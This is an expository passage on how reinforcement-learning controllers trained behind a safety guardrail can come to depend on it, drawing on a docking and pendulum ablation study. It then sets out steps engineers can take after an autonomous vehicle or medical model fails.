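### A controller trained behind its guardrail

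In reinforcement learning, a guardrail that is active during training replaces dangerous commands before they reach the machine, which makes training safer. It can also leave the controller with no reason to learn caution. The reward depends on the command the machine carries out:

$$R(s, u) = r\bigl(s,\, G(s, u)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $u$ is the learned command, $G(s, u)$ is the command after the guardrail has corrected it, and $r$ is the reward for the result. If a reckless command and a sensible one both result in the same gentle braking after the guardrail, they earn the same reward. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward whenever the guardrail intervenes makes the sensible command the better choice.

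Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested how much this matters. They trained 880 controllers in simulation, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, guardrail and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions without approaching too fast. They ran each trained controller 100 times with the guardrail and without it. The table shows average docking success for controllers trained with PPO, a common learning method. One type of guardrail simulates the path its fallback would take, as Auto GCAS does, and the other uses a formula for the safe set.

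| Task | Guardrail | Penalty in training | Success with guardrail | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | Simulated path | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Simulated path | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | Simulated path | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Simulated path | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Two dimensions | Formula | No | 85% | 83% |
| Two dimensions | Formula | Yes | 88% | 89% |

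The controllers in the first row had come to depend on the guardrail. The penalty reduced this dependence in two dimensions but did not remove it. Results varied widely among the ten controllers of each kind, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that chance in the training run determines which ones become dependent.

A controller can dock successfully and still break safety limits. The controllers in the fifth row docked well without the guardrail, but they broke a safety limit on an average of 155 of the 230 steps in each run. Those trained with the penalty did so on about one step in 703. Controllers trained with neither a guardrail nor a penalty broke the limits on about half of their steps, so the violations in the fifth row were probably due more to the missing penalty than to the guardrail.

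Another training method recorded the guardrail's corrected command as if the controller had chosen it. On the pendulum task, PPO controllers trained this way stayed within the limit for all 200 steps with the guardrail, but for only 65 on average without it. A team that retrains a driving model on fleet recordings could repeat this mistake if the recordings contain only the final command, so the team should store the model's own command and the guardrail's correction separately.

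Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a penalty for violations and no guardrail was consistently among the best methods. They recommend using a guardrail with a penalty when training itself must be safe, as on real hardware. Their tests used simple simulated tasks, and a car's controller may behave differently.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) is more favourable to training with a guardrail. Its controllers also learn how long to wait between commands, and those with the guardrail needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer commands per run. But in a variant with a fixed waiting time, the guardrail intervened on 80.6 percent of steps in a pendulum task. That variant worked much like a conventional controller, and the learned part contributed little.

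Dependence on a guardrail may be acceptable if the guardrail is always available, but engineers can no longer count the controller as a separate layer of protection in their safety argument. If the guardrail in the first row failed, docking would fail about two times in three. Testing the controller alone in a simulator reveals this before anyone relies on it.

### What to do after a failure

These differences suggest that when a system in use has failed dangerously, engineers should first restrict its use, because a restriction works before anyone knows the cause. Austin's school district asked Waymo for such a restriction during the hours when children travel to and from school. The National Academies committee notes that carmakers already switch off features in some higher-risk situations. In the pedestrian example, keeping the cars off the road on rainy nights immediately cuts the misses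 from 298 to 98, but means giving up 2 percent of the encounters.

The restriction should at first cover more than the exact conditions of the failure, since one crash at night in rain doesn't show whether the darkness or the rain caused it. A hospital can go back to having doctors decide sepsis doses themselves, but withdrawing an insulin pump can itself be dangerous.

The next step is to add a limit that would have prevented the harm regardless of why the model made the mistake, if such a limit exists. With the strong guardrail, the restricted fleet has about 10 misses. In a case like sepsis, this step may not help much, and the restriction has to stay in place until the model improves.

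Correcting the data comes after that, because it takes longest and depends on a diagnosis. Cars that the restriction keeps in the depot on rainy nights record nothing, so the team has to send out cars with safety drivers or use a simulator. Where an approved FDA change plan makes retraining quicker than adding a limit, retraining can come first.

The team then tests the new model without the guardrail, to find regressions and any dependence on the guardrail. After resetting the guardrail's thresholds, it tests the guardrail on the new model's errors. Finally, it tests the two together, because their separate failure rates don't show how often both fail at once.

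The team should wait until then to lift the restriction. Lifting it as soon as the weaker guardrail is in place would raise the misses from 10 to 110 per million encounters, and nearly all of the increase would come from the conditions that caused the first failure. With both the weaker guardrail and the night data, the figure is 20. The team can lift the restriction in a few places first, and decide beforehand how many missed pedestrians in the rain would be enough to reinstate it.
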